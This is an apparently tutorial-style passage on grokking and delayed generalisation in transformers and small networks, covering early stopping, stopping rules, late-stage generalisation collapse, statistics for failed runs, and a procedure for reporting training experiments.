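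Early stopping has also led researchers to conclude that transformers cannot learn a task. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) re-examined one such claim about English grammar. In one task, models turned statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim has barked", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives "Can the dog that swim has barked?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Has the dog that can swim barked?". The training sentences fitted both rules, so only new sentence structures could show which one a model had learned.

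Murty and colleagues trained transformers with ten random seeds at each of several depths for 300,000 steps. Models at the best depth averaged below 40% on new question structures when ordinary validation accuracy would have ended training, and nearly 90% by the end. Earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20% on such structures. On a second task, choosing the right form of a verb, the average rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

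Longer training is only part of the explanation. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but very shallow and very deep models mostly failed even after 300,000 steps, and the earlier studies used models with one to three layers or twelve. The headline figures also come from the depth that worked best, so they are somewhat inflated.

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) distinguishes this kind of delay from classic grokking. In the division experiment, the network moved from memorising to generalising, and the change was visible on held-out equations. The grammar models moved from one general rule to another, which ordinary validation data could not show because both rules gave the right answers on it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise lists, among the extensions of grokking, findings that some desirable quantities keep improving after ordinary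 validation performance levels off.

Validation loss can mislead even when the validation set contains the right kind of examples. Csordás and colleagues found that accuracy and loss on new combinations could both rise, because the loss on wrong answers grew by more than the loss on right answers fell. Stopping when the loss rises would end such a run while the model was still improving. The researchers recommend using accuracy to choose checkpoints and settings.

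### One run under several stopping rules

Wang and colleagues' main two-hop run shows how much the conclusion can depend on the rule.

| Stopping rule | Step at which training ends | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy reaches 99% | 14,000 | At most about 9% | 0% |
| ID accuracy gains less than 1 point in 2,500 steps after saturation | By about 242,000 | Somewhere between 9% and 100% | 0% |
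| ID accuracy is nearly perfect | About 700,000 | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| 3,000 epochs | 1.84 million | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| 2 million steps | 2 million | Nearly 100% | 0% |

The limit in the second row comes from how much ID accuracy could still rise. After saturation, it had at most 91 points left to gain, and the run would continue only if it gained at least one point every 2,500 steps. The run could therefore last at most 91 × 2,500 = 227,500 more steps. A rule that monitored validation loss might have stopped it even earlier, as it would have in the division experiment.

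If training had stopped when training accuracy saturated, the transformer would have seemed to have barely learned to compose. Waiting for in-distribution (ID) accuracy to rise would have given the right result on both ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) queries, but only because OOD accuracy never rose. In Kohli and colleagues' looped transformers, OOD accuracy began to rise only after ID accuracy was nearly perfect. Stopping at that point would have hidden the difference between the two architectures, since both would have scored almost perfectly on ID queries and zero on OOD queries.

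Even a limit of 2 million steps does not treat the architectures equally. The two studies used the same batch size and number of training examples, so their steps and epochs are directly comparable. The last column multiplies the number of steps by the number of layers that each input passes through, as a rough measure of computation:

| Model | Steps | Epochs | OOD result | Steps × layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
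| Standard, 8 layers | 2.0 million | 3,265 | Zero | 16 million |
| Looped, 4 layers × 4 loops | 1.2 million | 2,000 | Converged | 20 million |
| Looped, 4 layers × 2 loops | 4.3 million | 7,000 | Converged | 34 million |

With a limit of 2 million steps, the four-loop model would have succeeded, but the two-loop model would have stopped less than halfway to convergence. If each looped model had received the same computation as the standard model, the four-loop run would have ended at step 1 million, also before convergence, and a researcher might have concluded that looping does not help.

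Kohli and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of Wang and colleagues' value, which may have slowed their models down. Their own eight-layer standard transformer is therefore the better comparison.

### When more training makes a model worse

A network that has learned to generalise can also lose that ability if training continues. Prakash and Martin (*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, 2026) trained a three-layer network on a small set of handwritten digits for about 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around step 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect, a pattern they call anti-grokking. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalise.

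The abstract describes a collapse to chance level, but guessing among ten digits would score 10%, and the digit network still scored above that. The collapse happened with the training data unchanged, unlike ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues produced by shrinking the training set.

A second paper by Prakash and Martin, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), extends Wang and colleagues' two-hop experiment. The transformer learned to answer unseen ID compositions and later lost a substantial part of that ability, while training accuracy again stayed close to perfect. Long training does not always cause this loss, since Zhang and colleagues' transformer still had ID-ID accuracy near 100% after very long training. In the digit network, a weight decay of 0.01 reduced the fall in accuracy but did not prevent it.

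The weight norm did not reveal the collapse, and neither did three other measures from earlier grokking research. Prakash and Martin propose one that needs only the weights. They shuffle the entries of a layer's N × M weight matrix (with N at least as large as M) and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which describe how the size of the matrix is spread over different directions. For independent random entries with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues should lie below

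λ₊ = σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

They call an eigenvalue far above this limit a correlation trap. Shuffling destroys any pattern that depends on where the entries are, so a trap must come from the values themselves, such as a few enormous weights or an average far from zero. The networks had almost no traps while they generalised, but the number rose when test accuracy fell.

Accuracy on a good held-out set shows the collapse directly, so the method is mainly useful for published models whose training data are unavailable. Its results are harder to interpret for those models, because some traps are harmless. Prakash and Martin also found traps in some large language models, but this does not by itself show that those models have lost any ability.

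Csordás and colleagues saw a more sudden failure in some standard transformers. Accuracy dropped to zero before training had finished and never recovered. Using a smaller network or sharing weights between layers usually prevented it.

Because of such failures, the last checkpoint may not be the best one. Someone who wants a working model should save checkpoints throughout the run and choose among them on a validation set of the right kind. The final score should come from a separate test set, because the highest of many validation scores is likely to be inflated by chance. If 100 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 50% and their scores on 200 queries varied independently, the highest score would be about 59%. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice, but it still favours long runs with many checkpoints.

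Researchers should also state whether success means reaching a threshold once or staying above it. Ootani counted a run as successful if its best held-out accuracy reached 70%, and Murty and colleagues counted seeds whose accuracy eventually crossed 80%. Both definitions are suitable for testing whether a network can find the rule, but they don't show whether it keeps the rule.

### What a set of failed runs shows

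Suppose that each run has the same probability p of succeeding within the step limit, and that the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | Success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
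| 59 | 5% |

A method that fails on five seeds could still work almost half the time. A larger test set does not help, because 10,000 queries to one trained model still come from one run. Five checkpoints from the same run also count as only one run.

Another limit is that the calculation applies only to the settings the runs shared. Ootani's tiny network on ab + cd modulo 10 failed in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the table, which leaves a success rate of up to 26% plausible at that setting. Four of ten runs succeeded with 20% of the table, and all ten did with 30%.

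The success rate depends on the accuracy threshold used to define success. In Ootani's runs on addition modulo 10 with a weight decay of 0.1, 90% of seeds reached 70% accuracy, but only 70% of seeds reached 80% accuracy. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the curves can make the same runs look better or worse.

The formula also treats each run as either a success or a failure. An accuracy curve that stays at zero for 3,000 epochs is stronger evidence against success soon afterwards than one that has risen to 60% and is still climbing. Besides the number of failed runs, the evidence against OOD composition in standard transformers also includes the same flat curves found by several groups and experiments on the network's internals that located the fault.

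The average delay depends heavily on the step limit if one leaves out censored runs, which had not generalised when training stopped. Manir and Rupa's five delays for a two-layer perceptron were 20,000, 26,000, 32,000, 210,000 and more than 400,000 steps. If they had stopped 100,000 steps after saturation, the mean delay of the successful runs would have been 26,000 steps. With their actual limit, it is 72,000. The median is 32,000 either way if one counts the censored runs as longer than the limit.

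When runs stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier estimate from medical statistics gives the share of runs that would still not have generalised after t steps:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every time up to t at which at least one run generalised. At each of these times, dᵢ is the number of runs that generalised and nᵢ is the number still training just before. For the five perceptron runs, the estimate after 32,000 steps is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4.

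The estimate assumes that researchers stop runs for reasons unrelated to whether or when those runs would generalise. If they instead end the runs that look hopeless and extend the promising ones, the remaining runs make generalisation look faster and more common than it is.

### Waiting or adding data

Training for longer is rarely the only way to deal with delayed generalisation. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved for a form of linear regression that a model can fit its training data early, continue to generalise poorly long afterwards and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error. Their bounds relate the length of the delay to the training settings, and the right settings eliminate it. They infer that avoiding the delay does not require a new architecture. This result is a good reason to tune weight decay and the learning rate before starting a much longer run.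 It does not show that tuning would let a standard transformer compose out-of-distribution facts, which is a different problem from a delay.

Training on more compositions can also replace waiting for grokking. Based on its results with looped transformers, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* recommends training until grokking when compositions are scarce and stopping at saturation when they are plentiful.

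It is hard to know when compositions are plentiful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stopping when training accuracy saturated would have sacrificed little held-out accuracy at φ = 18 but a great deal at φ = 7.2. The practical test is to measure held-out accuracy for each kind of query at that point. If accuracy is already near its ceiling for every kind that matters, there is little to gain from training further.

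These two runs also allow a rough comparison between the cost of adding data and the cost of training for longer. Raising φ from 7.2 to 18 added 410,400 compositions and saved about 675,000 steps, or 1.6 steps per composition. None of Wang and colleagues' runs took more than 96 hours, including the one of 2 million steps, so 1.6 steps took less than a third of a second. If a program can generate correct compositions, adding them is clearly cheaper than training for longer. If a person has to write and check each one, training for longer is cheaper for a model of this size. The balance shifts towards adding compositions for a large model, because each step costs far more.

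Adding compositions to the training data also leaves the model less to infer. Training on compositions that use the OOD facts is a sensible way to fix a model intended for use, but the test can then no longer show whether the model composes facts it has seen only individually.

When data are scarce, the coverage of the examples matters. Ootani trained a single network on 160 examples of ab + cd modulo 10, and it failed in all ten runs. He then used the same number of examples to train two specialist networks, 80 for multiplication and 80 for addition, and combined their answers. With a weight decay of 0.1, this succeeded in all ten runs. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full table, while 80 examples cover 80% of the multiplication or addition table. Writing out the intermediate products and sum for the single network did not help, so the gain came from coverage rather than the extra detail.

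Memorising small tables was enough to pass the test, so the pipeline's success is not evidence that it learned the rule for addition. In most runs, the addition network was much more accurate on sums it had seen in training than on unseen ones. This is acceptable for someone who needs right answers, but not for someone studying generalisation.

### A procedure

1. **Write down the claim and the budget.** Give the budget in steps, epochs and approximate computation. If a similar model has succeeded on the task, allow at least as much training as it needed. For a standard transformer on the two-hop graph, the two-loop model's 4.3 million steps are a reasonable minimum.

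2. **Make separate validation and test sets for the generalisation that matters.** Csordás and colleagues recommend this for new combinations as well as for ordinary examples, and suggest making the test set harder than the validation set. On the two-hop graph, one can divide the 2,000 OOD facts into two groups of 1,000 before building the queries. Each group then supplies only about 500 OOD-OOD queries instead of 1,000, because both facts in a query must come from the same group. Leave out the remaining queries, which mix the groups.

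3. **Fix the seeds and the definition of success.** Five seeds are enough to find a method that usually works. To claim that a method succeeds less than 5% of the time, one needs at least 59 failures and no successes. When comparing two settings, use the same seeds for both.

4. **Save checkpoints on a logarithmic schedule.** Doubling the interval from step 1,000 takes only 12 checkpoints to pass 2 million steps. After accuracy rises, save them at regular intervals as well, so that a late collapse does not go unnoticed.

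5. **Track progress measures, but decide in advance what they can change.** A readable bridge is a weak reason to extend a run on its own, because it also appears in standard transformers that never answer OOD queries correctly. Growing causal influence on the answer is a better one. If the plan allows an extension, extend every unfinished seed by the same amount.

6. **Run a positive control.** Train the same code on a task that the network should be able to learn, such as ID composition. If that fails too, the result probably reflects the settings or a bug.

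7. **State the result with its limits.** For Wang and colleagues' longest run, a careful statement would be that an eight-layer standard transformer, trained at φ = 7.2 with a weight decay of 0.1, composed no OOD facts within 2 million steps, or about 3,265 passes over the data. "Transformers cannot compose separately learned facts" is a much larger claim, and later experiments have already contradicted it.
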